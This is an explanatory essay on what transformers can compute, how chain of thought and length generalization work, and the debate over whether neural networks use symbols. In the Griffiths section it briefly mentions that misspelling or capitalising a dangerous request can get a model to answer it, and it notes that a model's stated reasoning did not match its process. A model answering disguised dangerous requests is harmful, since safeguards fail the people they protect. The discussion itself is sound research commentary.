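TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of simple gates can solve with a fixed number of layers. Each gate can test whether at least k of its inputs are 1, and the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input's length. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer that answers without writing intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assumed that the number of bits in each internal value grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. This allows more precision than real networks have, because they keep the number of bits fixed.

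Tracking five cups through a list of swaps is probably outside TC⁰. A person only has to remember the current order, one of 120, and update it after each swap. Nobody has found fixed-depth TC⁰ circuits that handle lists of every length, and most complexity theorists believe that none exist. Evaluating nested logical formulas and solving systems of linear equations are also probably outside TC⁰. All of this depends on unproved conjectures, but Eric Allender proved in 1999 that the permanent, the subject of the VP ≠ VNP proof, lies outside TC⁰.

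Merrill and Sabharwal warn that these limits apply only to large enough inputs. A network could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which would take ten rounds for 1,000 swaps. A few dozen layers might therefore handle any list of swaps a user would type. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for linear equations.

The results also depend on small details of the mathematical model. Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that transformers cannot compute parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of ones. In 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak built a transformer that can. Strobl and colleagues explain that both results are correct because Hahn required the network to give confident outputs on long strings and to respond smoothly to small changes, and each of Chiang and Cholak's two constructions breaks one of these conditions.

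### What written steps add

When a model writes a chain of thought, each new token depends on all the text so far. A 12-layer network that writes 100 tokens can therefore do 1,200 layers of processing in sequence. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much this helps for an input of n tokens.

| Written steps | What the transformer can solve | Example |
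|---|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ | Long multiplication |
| About log n | At most what a computer can do with about log n bits of working memory | No known gain |
| About n | At least every task that needs only a fixed amount of memory | Tracking cups |
| A polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time | Linear equations |

The proof of the gains in the last two rows uses a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine, and attention retrieves the last symbol written on the current square. The construction needs some unusual features, such as preventing a position from attending to itself. The upper limits hold with or without these features.

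Chain of thought also helps when a transformer's precision is fixed. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) recounts a result by Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, who showed that a transformer with fixed depth and precision can solve inherently serial problems by writing out intermediate steps. Without those steps, it would need more layers as the problems grew.

### Why training can miss a method

A proof that some setting of the weights solves a problem does not show that training will find that setting. Bai and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads per layer on four-digit multiplication in two ways. With ordinary training on questions and answers, it got less than 1 per cent of products right, and a 12-layer version did no better. With Deng and colleagues' method of gradually removing the written intermediate steps, the two-layer network got 100 per cent, so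 its earlier failure came from the training method and not from its size.

The successful network computes products of digits in its first layer and stores them at different positions. Its second layer collects the products needed for each digit of the answer. The ordinary network learned the two lowest digits and the highest one early and the third-lowest later, but it never learned the four remaining middle digits, which depend on the most products. Its training got stuck where no small change to the weights led towards the full method.

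Bai and colleagues then made the ordinary network predict the running sum, sₖ + rₖ₋₁, alongside each digit. With this extra training signal, it got 99 per cent right without seeing a chain of thought. But the signal came from people who knew how to multiply, so this is another case of a hand-written rule helping during training.

### Which methods extend to longer inputs

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied when a transformer trained on short inputs will also succeed on long ones. They considered an ideal learner that sees every input up to some length and picks the simplest transformer that fits them all. They proved that, once the training inputs are long enough, this transformer will also be correct on longer inputs if the task can be solved by a restricted kind of method. The method may count tokens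 and compare the counts, but it may use position only by looking a fixed distance back or by following a repeating pattern, such as every third token.

Copying a text fits this description if no word occurs twice. The network finds its last written word in the original text and writes the word that follows. This fails for "the cat chased the dog" because "the" comes before both "cat" and "dog".

Huang and colleagues proved that no method of the permitted kind can copy every text. Their proof splits the input between Alice, who sees the first half, and Bob, who sees the second. If such a method solves a task, Alice can send Bob everything he needs in a message whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. But to check whether the two halves are identical, Bob needs Alice's whole half. For much the same reason, such methods cannot add two long numbers.

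Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They found a permitted method for 13 of 17 simple formal languages and proved that none exists for the other four. The transformers handled the longer inputs for those 13 languages but failed on the other four. One of the failed tasks resembles reading a list of "on", "off" and "wait" signals and saying whether the light is on. An older kind of recurrent network handled all 17 languages well. The theory applies to an ideal learner, not ordinary training, and does not establish how long the training inputs must be.

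Written steps do not remove the problem. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) proved that, with a fixed vocabulary and standard ways of marking position, chains of thought that generalize reliably to longer inputs can solve only problems in TC⁰. The gains in the last two rows of the table are possible in principle, but a model trained on short chains probably won't achieve them when it needs much longer ones.

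Kraus and colleagues identify two obstacles, copying from an arbitrary place and finding a variable's latest value, and offer a remedy for each:

- **Signposts.** Each item in the input gets its own marker, such as a number, so the network can find its place by matching the marker.
- **Recorded changes.** The chain of thought records "0 → 1" instead of just "1". If a variable has changed to 1 three times and from 1 twice, its value must now be 1. The network can work this out by counting, without finding the latest entry.

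With both remedies and an unlimited supply of markers, the ideal learner can learn any computation in a form that works at any length. Kraus and colleagues also trained small transformers on lengths up to 30 and tested them up to 60. With recorded changes, the models computed parity reliably at twice the training length. On a task similar to tracking cups, signposts alone extended success to 1.7 times the training length, and adding recorded changes helped further. Asking three pretrained language models to use numbers as signposts also improved their results, mostly on longer problems.

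The theory agrees with some of the measured failures. SCAN's longer action lists repeat the same few actions many times, so a network that finds its place by matching recent words will lose it. In the Tower of Hanoi, a model that has written 100 moves has to find where each disk last went, which is the second obstacle that Kraus and colleagues describe. But a small chance of error on each move would also produce that failure. The theory does not explain why Claude went wrong so early in the river-crossing puzzle, or why models kept using "len" in its usual sense after a swap, because neither case involved a long input.

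A network whose design matches the method can avoid these problems. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) laid out the digit products of two binary numbers on a grid and trained a network with 321 weights to update each cell from its neighbours. After training on numbers of two to six bits, the network multiplied every tested pair correctly, up to 4,096 bits, or more than 1,200 decimal digits. A transformer trained on the same grid learned single updates perfectly, but failed on larger grids when it had to repeat the update many times.

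The comparison favours Wei's network because the starting grid already contains every digit product, so the network only has to add and carry. Wei also chose a design that applies one local rule everywhere, as the school method does. The result is therefore better evidence for building in the right structure than for learning without it.

### Compiling rules into a transformer

Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, avoided training altogether. They wrote a program in a small language of condition–action rules and built a compiler that turns such programs into a transformer's weights. One task is to infer a pattern from a single example and apply it. The example turns "B C V D E" into "D E V B C", and the network has to do the same to "F G V J K L". The compiled program does roughly this:

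1. It labels the parts of the example. "V" is the separator because it also appears in the new string, "B C" fills the first slot and "D E" the second.
2. It reads the order of the parts in the example's answer: second slot, separator, first slot.
3. It labels the new string in the same way, so "F G" fills the first slot and "J K L" the second.
4. It writes the answer one symbol at a time. At each step it either continues the current slot or, if that slot is finished, starts the next one. The result is "J K L V F G".

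Each layer carries out one rule. Part of each position's vector holds a variable, such as which slot the symbol belongs to. Comparing queries with keys tests the rule's condition, and the value that attention brings back carries out its action. Smolensky and colleagues know what each weight does because they chose them all. They also proved that the rule language can express any computation a computer can perform.

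This shows that attention can process symbols by explicit rules, even when the symbols mean nothing, but not that training produces such rules. Smolensky and colleagues state that their work concerns "computability, and not learnability". Their transformer differs from the usual kind because each attention operation selects one position instead of blending several. Fodor and Pylyshyn would probably have accepted the result, because they agreed that a network could implement a symbol system. The closest evidence from trained models is the attention heads that Yang and colleagues found in Llama3-70B, although the roles in those heads were only approximately abstract.

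### The limits of rule systems

A hand-written program for addition is exact at any length, provided the computer has enough memory. No such guarantee exists for ordinary trained transformers. But exact rules do not always produce an answer. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved independently in 1936 that no program can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it has a proof. With unlimited time and memory, a prover such as Vampire or E can find a proof if one exists. If none exists, the search may never end, and there is no general way to know when to stop waiting. A transformer that writes unlimited steps has the same limit, because it is equivalent to a Turing machine.

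Rules also cover only what their authors foresaw. Smolensky and colleagues, who favour symbolic explanations, write that decades of attempts to reduce natural language to such rules did not capture its full richness. A grammar that covered all of English would generalise perfectly, but nobody has written one. Theorems about input length do not help a translator whose rules confuse the Polish for "worries" with the Polish for "the dead".

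Proofs that a transformer cannot solve a problem apply only when inputs can be of any length. If input length has a fixed maximum, a large enough network could store every answer. A parity table for all 20-bit strings has 1,048,576 entries, which a modern network could hold. Every real model has a maximum input length, so a proof about parity cannot show whether a particular model counts the ones or has memorised the table.

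## Competing readings of the record

Researchers agree on most of these results but draw opposite conclusions from them. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what "symbol" should mean. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) argue that people who know the same system well can judge it very differently because they start from different, often unstated, assumptions.

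### Symbols as agreements between people

Santoro and colleagues take their idea of a symbol from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who distinguished symbols from icons and indices. An icon resembles what it stands for, as a portrait does. An index has a physical or temporal link to what it stands for, as smoke does to fire. A symbol, such as a country's flag, is tied to what it stands for only by agreement among people. On this account, a symbol needs an interpreter as well as a mark and a meaning.

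Newell and Simon would have called Mathematica a physical symbol system because it manipulates formulas by exact rules. But Santoro and colleagues would presumably not call it a symbol user, since it cannot treat its notation as a convention that someone chose and could change. They also deny that symbols must be discrete, noting that listeners find meaning in continuous changes of pitch and volume.

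They therefore judge symbol use by behaviour. The table lists five of their six traits and how they judged the AI of 2021 on each. The remaining trait is that symbol use is graded, meaning each of these abilities comes in degrees.

| Trait | What a symbol user does | Verdict in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Receptive | Picks up a convention from a definition or an example | The main strength of AI |
| Constructive | Invents useful new terms and concepts | Some success, but only when prompted |
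| Embedded | Interprets each symbol in the light of the others | Partly present |
| Malleable | Changes a symbol's meaning on purpose | No clear case |
| Meaningful | Understands why its reasoning works and can explain it | Little evidence |

Language models now make useful constructions in pursuit of a goal, though Santoro and colleagues saw little sign of this in the models they considered. They said a model would provide stronger evidence if it invented a term to clarify its own explanation or constructed a new mathematical concept to prove something. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was a new object built for a purpose, and Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea for adapting Stepanov's method to the Riemann hypothesis. Both are useful constructions, though neither is quite a new concept of the kind that "gene" once was.

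The verdict on malleability fits the 2023 tests. When a Python program explicitly changed a convention by swapping the names "len" and "print", the models mostly kept to the old meanings. The best test of meaningfulness is Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition of 36 and 59, where the model's explanation did not match the process it used. Santoro and colleagues think such gaps matter for ethics too. A system that follows a rule against racial discrimination without understanding its purpose could discriminate just as much by using people's neighbourhoods as a proxy for race.

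The weakest part of the theory is its account of how symbol use will arise. Santoro and colleagues expect fluency to emerge when learning systems take part in human social life. Their example is an experiment in which people and artificial agents controlled figures in a virtual playroom and gave each other instructions, such as to fetch a blue duck. The agents learned by imitating more than 600,000 episodes of people playing together. The advances in mathematics did not depend on this kind of social interaction. AlphaProof learned largely from Lean's checks of its proofs. Lake and Baroni's 2023 network also learned without it, from small, randomly generated artificial languages.

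Santoro and colleagues could reply that training on text written by people is a kind of immersion in human culture, and they do count large datasets of human behaviour as immersion. But on that reading, nearly any success by a language model would confirm their theory, which would no longer explain why solitary practice against a checker helped so much.

### Symbols as a description of the problem

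Griffiths and colleagues rely on a distinction that David Marr introduced in the study of vision. One can explain bird flight through aerodynamics, which covers why wings give lift, or through feathers, muscles and bones, which covers how a bird manages it. Likewise, one can describe a thinking system at three levels:

- **Computational:** the problem the system solves, and what an ideal solution would be.
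- **Algorithmic:** the steps and representations it uses to approximate that solution.
- **Implementation:** the physical parts that carry out the steps.

The computational description of integration is "find a formula whose derivative is the one given". This description fits a computer algebra system and a transformer equally well, although their steps have little in common.

Griffiths and colleagues consider three abilities that people once took as proof of symbols in the mind: recombining familiar parts, producing new structures, and learning from few examples. Networks now show all three to a considerable degree. For example, about 67 per cent of the sentences written by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure that did not appear in its training data. So these abilities no longer show that a mind works by symbolic steps. But networks acquired them only after training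 on data from symbolic systems, which Griffiths and colleagues take to include natural language, computer code and mathematics. They conclude that symbolic systems describe the problem and that networks approximate its solution.

They concede that language models train on trillions of words, whereas people learn a language from perhaps 10 to 100 million, and that models trained on only that much text are much less impressive. They also concede that misspelling or capitalising a dangerous request can get a model to answer it.

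Integration fits their reading well. Welleck and colleagues found that a transformer trained on 80 million correct examples often failed on sums of functions it could integrate separately. The symbolic rule is that the integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so researchers can measure how far the network fell short of it.

Translation fits this reading less well. Even a very small transformer beat Apertium's rules on Esperanto, a language so regular that those rules should have been hard to beat if a grammar fully described the problem.

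*LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (Boleda, 2025) gives a better account of this case. It describes language as both regular and messy. English verbs take "-ed" and prepositions never do. But "frightened" in "the frightened child" could be a verb form or an adjective, English speakers accept both "a group of students is crossing" and "a group of students are crossing", and no rule determines when to write "fast" and when to write "swift".

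Boleda argues that networks suit this mixture because some of the functions inside them can act either gradually or like a switch. One such function is the sigmoid:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The sigmoid function's output changes gradually near zero, from 0.38 at −0.5 to 0.62 at 0.5. Further out it is almost binary, giving 0.002 at −6 and 0.998 at 6. Training can therefore make one part of a network treat verb agreement as nearly all-or-nothing and another treat word meaning as a matter of degree. Boleda thinks this flexibility is one of the main reasons for the success of language models.

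Boleda's standard for "near-symbolic" processing is loose, though. A small part of the network can meet it by contributing causally to how the network handles one linguistic construction, even if that part doesn't apply a general rule. One well-known group of attention heads completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", but Griffiths and colleagues note that the group stops working when the sentence's syntax changes slightly.

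### Approximate symbols inside the network

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, Griffiths's co-author Thomas McCoy and colleagues go further, arguing that symbols describe the network itself as well as the problem. They place their view between two older ones. Eliminativists hold that the success of networks lets us drop symbols from theories of the mind. Implementationalists, including Fodor and Pylyshyn, hold that a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one. McCoy and colleagues defend limitivism, the position Smolensky proposed in 1988 that networks approach symbol systems in some limit but never exactly become them.

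McCoy and colleagues' main evidence comes from editing GPT-OSS's vectors to change either an item or its role. These edits altered the model's answers as predicted 90.3 per cent of the time on average. The model must therefore depend on something like those items and roles, but the researchers infer from the failed edits that it does not treat them exactly as a symbol system would.

The second inference is weaker than the first. The 90.3 per cent figure depends on both the network and the researchers' formula, so edits to an exactly symbolic network would also sometimes fail if the formula described the roles slightly wrongly. Their comparison of sentence vectors is better evidence. A separate network trained to rebuild sentences from GPT-OSS's own vectors did better when given the formula's tidier versions, which suggests that GPT-OSS's vectors contain the tidy structure plus something else.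 McCoy and colleagues leave open whether that something else is noise or contributes to the model's abilities, for example in handling the parts of language that do not follow rules.

They also leave open which limit they mean. It could be more training, a larger network, higher numerical precision or less noise. The transformer that learned to follow chains of variables kept its shortcut even after long training had made its answers nearly perfect, which counts against training as the relevant limit, at least for this network.

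McCoy and colleagues suggest that scores on COGS are low because networks may be regular only about combinations they have seen. They illustrate this with word2vec, an older program that stores a separate vector for each word. Researchers reported that, with its vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" came out close to "queen". If "queen" had never appeared in the training text, nothing would have moved its vector to the right place, and the sum would not have worked. McCoy and colleagues have not yet tested this explanation on transformers.

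### Patterns with rules bolted on

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that networks learn well but generalise badly, and that symbolic systems do the reverse. He thinks AI needs three things from the symbolic tradition:

1. Operations on variables, as in y = 3x + 2, which gives 11 when x is 3 whether or not anyone has seen that case before.
2. Structured representations, so that "horse rides astronaut" reliably differs from "astronaut rides horse".
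3. Records that keep individuals apart from the kinds they belong to. He blames the lack of these for models' invented facts.

Marcus (2025), in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, credits much of the recent progress to symbolic components. OpenAI's o3 could write Python code and run it in an interpreter. At the launch of xAI's Grok 4, a graph of scores on a hard set of questions showed diminishing returns from more training and a large jump when the model could use tools. Marcus also argues that searching through several solutions and training on rule-generated data are borrowed from symbolic AI. But he also writes that attaching a code interpreter to a language model may not lead to general intelligence, and that o3 invented facts more often than its predecessor. Belle and Marcus, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, similarly argue that larger models alone will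 not be enough.

Many researchers agree with him that hybrids are needed. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports a 2025 survey of members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which the vast majority said neural networks alone could not reach human-level intelligence. The same article gives a practical argument for hybrids from Jiayuan Mao, who studies robot learning. A purely neural system needed 700,000 examples to answer questions about the positions of objects with 99 per cent accuracy. Mao's hybrid, which used a network to recognise the objects and a symbolic program to reason about them, needed a tenth as many for the same accuracy, and still reached 92 per cent with a hundredth as many.

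Other prominent researchers disagree. Sutton told the reporter that adding hand-crafted symbolic parts is probably a mistake, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, has called such approaches incompatible with how networks learn. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling considers the argument a distraction and uses whatever works.

Marcus's best evidence comes from tasks with known rules. His *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes an experiment by Timothy Duggan and colleagues at Tufts University in which robots played the Tower of Hanoi with blocks. With three blocks, a hybrid with a symbolic planner succeeded 95 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the better of two purely neural controllers. With four blocks, which the hybrid had not encountered before, it succeeded 78 per cent of the time and both neural controllers failed. The hybrid also used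 nearly a hundred times less energy. As Marcus notes, the hybrid was built for this task, so the result shows the value of a planner where the rules are known.

The evidence is weaker for the claim that symbolic tools explain recent gains in general. In Shalyt and colleagues' test of integrals and other university problems, running Python helped GPT-4o a great deal but did not help the reasoning models, which had learned to do the same work without it. The gold-medal systems at the 2025 mathematical Olympiad also worked without a proof checker.

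Marcus could answer that the reasoning models trained on data from symbolic programs or against symbolic checkers, which is probably true. But if using such data in training makes a system neurosymbolic, then Lample and Charton's integrator was neurosymbolic, and so are most modern language models. The term would then cover both the older, weaker models and the newer ones, so it could not explain the difference between them.

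Marcus's forecasts have also fared badly. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) wrote that generative AI "will soon flame out", but two years later a general-purpose language model refuted the Jacobian conjecture.

### Tools and credit

Andrew Lampinen, who wrote the 2021 paper with Santoro, replies to Marcus's side in *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, arguing that classical symbol manipulation is not an innate part of human thought. People are good at spotting patterns and poor at formal logic, so they write equations down, and with practice learn to do approximately in their heads what they first did on paper. Researchers who favoured neural networks made this argument in 1986. In Lampinen's first study, people worked through examples of a simple algebraic structure, but almost none could then draw consistently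 correct formal conclusions about it. Even professional mathematicians publish proofs with errors, which would be surprising if they reasoned by exact rules.

Lampinen therefore sees Python, algebra software and Lean as tools for a model, just as they are for a mathematician. In his view, the intelligence lies in seeing which path might lead to a proof. He concludes that the recent results in mathematics do not vindicate symbolic theories of the mind.

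Marcus and Lampinen could both be right, because they are partly answering different questions. Marcus mostly asks which systems perform best, while Lampinen asks what thinking consists of. Looking at particular systems helps show who or what deserves credit for a result.

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. A language model reads a request and writes code, ordinary software runs the compiler and the tests, and the model reads the errors and tries again. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus credits Claude Code's success to the program around the model, whose source code had leaked. He describes a central part of that program with 3,167 lines, 486 branch points and up to 12 levels of nested conditions, and says Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

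He gives no test that separates the program's contribution from the model's. That would require running the same model inside a much simpler program, and an older model inside the same program. In his other essay, he singles out "version 4.6" of Claude Code as impressive. This is a hint of what the second test might show, because 4.6 is the version number of the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.6.

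Even with perfect data, the credit given to each part of a system need not add up to the total score. Suppose that an old model solves 5 per cent of tasks without tools and 20 per cent with them, and a new model solves 30 per cent without and 80 per cent with. Taking the tools away from the new model lowers the score by 50 points, and replacing it with the old model while keeping the tools lowers the score by 60. The two parts would then get 110 points of credit for a score of 80. It makes sense to ask how the score changes when one part is missing, but not what share of the score belongs to each part.

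The closest real data are OpenAI's Codeforces ratings. Running the published tests raised a fixed model's rating a great deal, and a newer model then raised it by even more. Compilers and tests catch bad programs but don't write any code, so the credit for the good programs belongs to the model. There is currently no measurement of how much the 486 branch points contributed.

AlphaProof used Lean to judge attempts during training, reject invalid steps during the search, and certify the finished proof. Certification made the proof trustworthy but no easier to find. A stronger model could probably have done the search without Lean, since the 2025 systems that wrote in English did better than AlphaProof.

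Lampinen's comparison with a mathematician is weakest on training. A mathematician who checks a derivation with algebra software learned mathematics by other means, whereas AlphaProof gained much of its skill by having Lean check a vast number of its attempts. Lampinen accepts that outside symbols can help in learning, but a tool that helped build an ability deserves more credit than one that only checks the result.

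The two agents also differ in how far the symbolic part guarantees the answer. Lean accepts only a valid proof of the stated theorem. Tests cover only the cases that someone wrote, and some of the programs written by Austin and colleagues' models passed tests but were wrong. A coding agent's user therefore relies on the model for any case the tests do not cover.

### How anyone would know

Buder-Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan (2022), in *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?*, collected seven properties that researchers had used to distinguish symbolic systems. They rejected most of these as definitions because non-symbolic systems can have them and symbolic systems can lack them.

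| Proposed mark | Problem |
|---|---|
| People can read the representations | People can interpret some features of networks, and symbolic computation can be too complex to follow |
| People programmed it by hand | This is about a system's origin and not how it computes |
| The symbols have meanings | A program can manipulate meaningless tokens |
| The units are discrete | Some early neural networks also used discrete units, and symbolic computation can be analogue |
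| It handles formulas with variables | The symbols may exist only in the input and output |
| It generalises beyond its training data | A network might do so by similarity alone |
| A processor reads and writes a separate memory | None; they keep this one |

Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues' objection to requiring meaning applies to Santoro and colleagues, whose definition depends on it. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues keep two criteria, a separate memory and the use of abstract rules. The rule "map any input to itself" is abstract, while "map a to a and b to b" is a list of cases, even for a system whose only inputs are a and b.

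They then show why good performance does not establish that a model has learned such a rule. The usual argument is that a rule describes the task and the model succeeds at the task, so the model must have learned the rule. That conclusion also requires that the model would fail without the rule, and researchers seldom had evidence for this.

In their own experiment, they fine-tuned the transformer T5 to classify strings by whether any letter occurs twice. In the training data, strings with a repeat used one set of ten letters, and strings without a repeat used another. When the test swapped the sets, T5 got 8 to 10 per cent right, because it had learned which letters went with which answer instead of the rule.

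That alone is not a failure of reasoning, since both rules fitted the training data perfectly. So Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues swapped the letters in about 10 per cent of the training examples, which made the shortcut wrong one time in ten. T5 still classified only 30 per cent of the repeats and 10 per cent of the other strings correctly, while guessing would have scored 50. When each answer used the same letters in training and the test used new ones, T5 got at least 96 per cent right. A researcher who had run only that easier test might have concluded that T5 had learned the abstract rule.

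T5 did better when it had to write out a copy or a reversal of the string, getting 72 to 75 per cent right even with no swapped examples in training. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues suggest that for each new letter it could look back at the input, find the right position, and copy whatever was there. If so, the text serves as the memory and the transformer as the processor, and the two together are a symbolic system even if the transformer alone is not. This would also explain why written steps and outside tools help so much. It supports either Marcus or Lampinen, depending on whether the text counts as part of the system.

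However, a chain of thought does not always work as a memory, the way written steps do for a person doing long division. Millière and Buckner cite studies in which the validity of a model's written steps had surprisingly little to do with whether its answer was right, and in which training on invalid or nonsensical steps even improved performance.

Millière and Buckner describe tests that come closer to the missing premise. Take a model completing "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are" and not "is". To show that it represents the subject as plural, a researcher would go through these steps:

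1. Train a simple program to read singular or plural from the model's vectors, and check it on new sentences.
2. Change that part of the vectors and see whether the verb changes to match.
3. Find sentences where the model chooses the wrong verb, and see whether the vectors also have the wrong number. If they do, correct them and see whether the verb comes right.

The last step matters because a state that represents something, rather than merely reacting to it, must be able to be wrong about it. Most measurements inside networks used only problems that the model had answered correctly, so this step is largely missing from the record.

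### Disputes about facts and disputes about a word

Nobody disputes what Mathematica does, but whether it uses symbols depends on the definition of a symbol. It does under Newell and Simon's definition and probably doesn't under that of Santoro and colleagues, and no experiment could decide between the two. Marcus and Lampinen likewise agree that language models call Python, but disagree about whether the interpreter is part of the system, as Marcus holds, or a tool outside it, as Lampinen does.

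Much of the argument about whether models "reason" is also about what the word means. On one account that Millière and Buckner discuss, a person reasons only by taking the premises to justify the conclusion. If language models have no beliefs, they cannot reason in this sense, however many theorems they prove. On a less demanding account, a process counts as reasoning if it works the same way whatever it is about. Inferring Q from P and "if P then Q" qualifies, but completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" does not, because it depends on those particular words. Whether models reason in this second sense is a factual question, and the evidence is mixed. Millière and Buckner cite research which found that a language model had a general mechanism for simple logical arguments, but that its knowledge of the world could override it.

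The dispute over Lake and Baroni's 2023 network is partly about facts and partly about which standard to apply. Critics showed that the network fails on small variations, such as more repetitions than it was trained on. Whether these failures matter depends on whether the network is supposed to match an ideal rule-follower or an ordinary person.

Griffiths and colleagues claim that networks need data from symbolic systems. This looks like an empirical claim, but it is hard to test for language because they count natural language as a symbolic system, so no language model could be a counterexample. Researchers could test it on other skills by varying how much code, logic or mathematics is in a model's training data.

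Whether tools will keep adding much as models improve is also a factual question, and anyone with access to a model can answer part of it by running the model with and without tools. The number of training examples a hybrid saves can be measured, as in Mao's experiment.

The disagreement between Griffiths's and McCoy's readings is also partly factual, since it concerns whether the parts of a network's vectors that don't fit the symbolic formula affect its output. Researchers could test this by replacing a language model's vectors with the formula's cleaner ones while it reads ordinary text, and measuring how well it predicts the next word. If its predictions stayed as good, the deviations would be noise. If they got worse, either the model relies on something the symbols leave out or the researchers' list of roles is incomplete. The test requires a list of roles for ordinary text, which nobody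 has yet.
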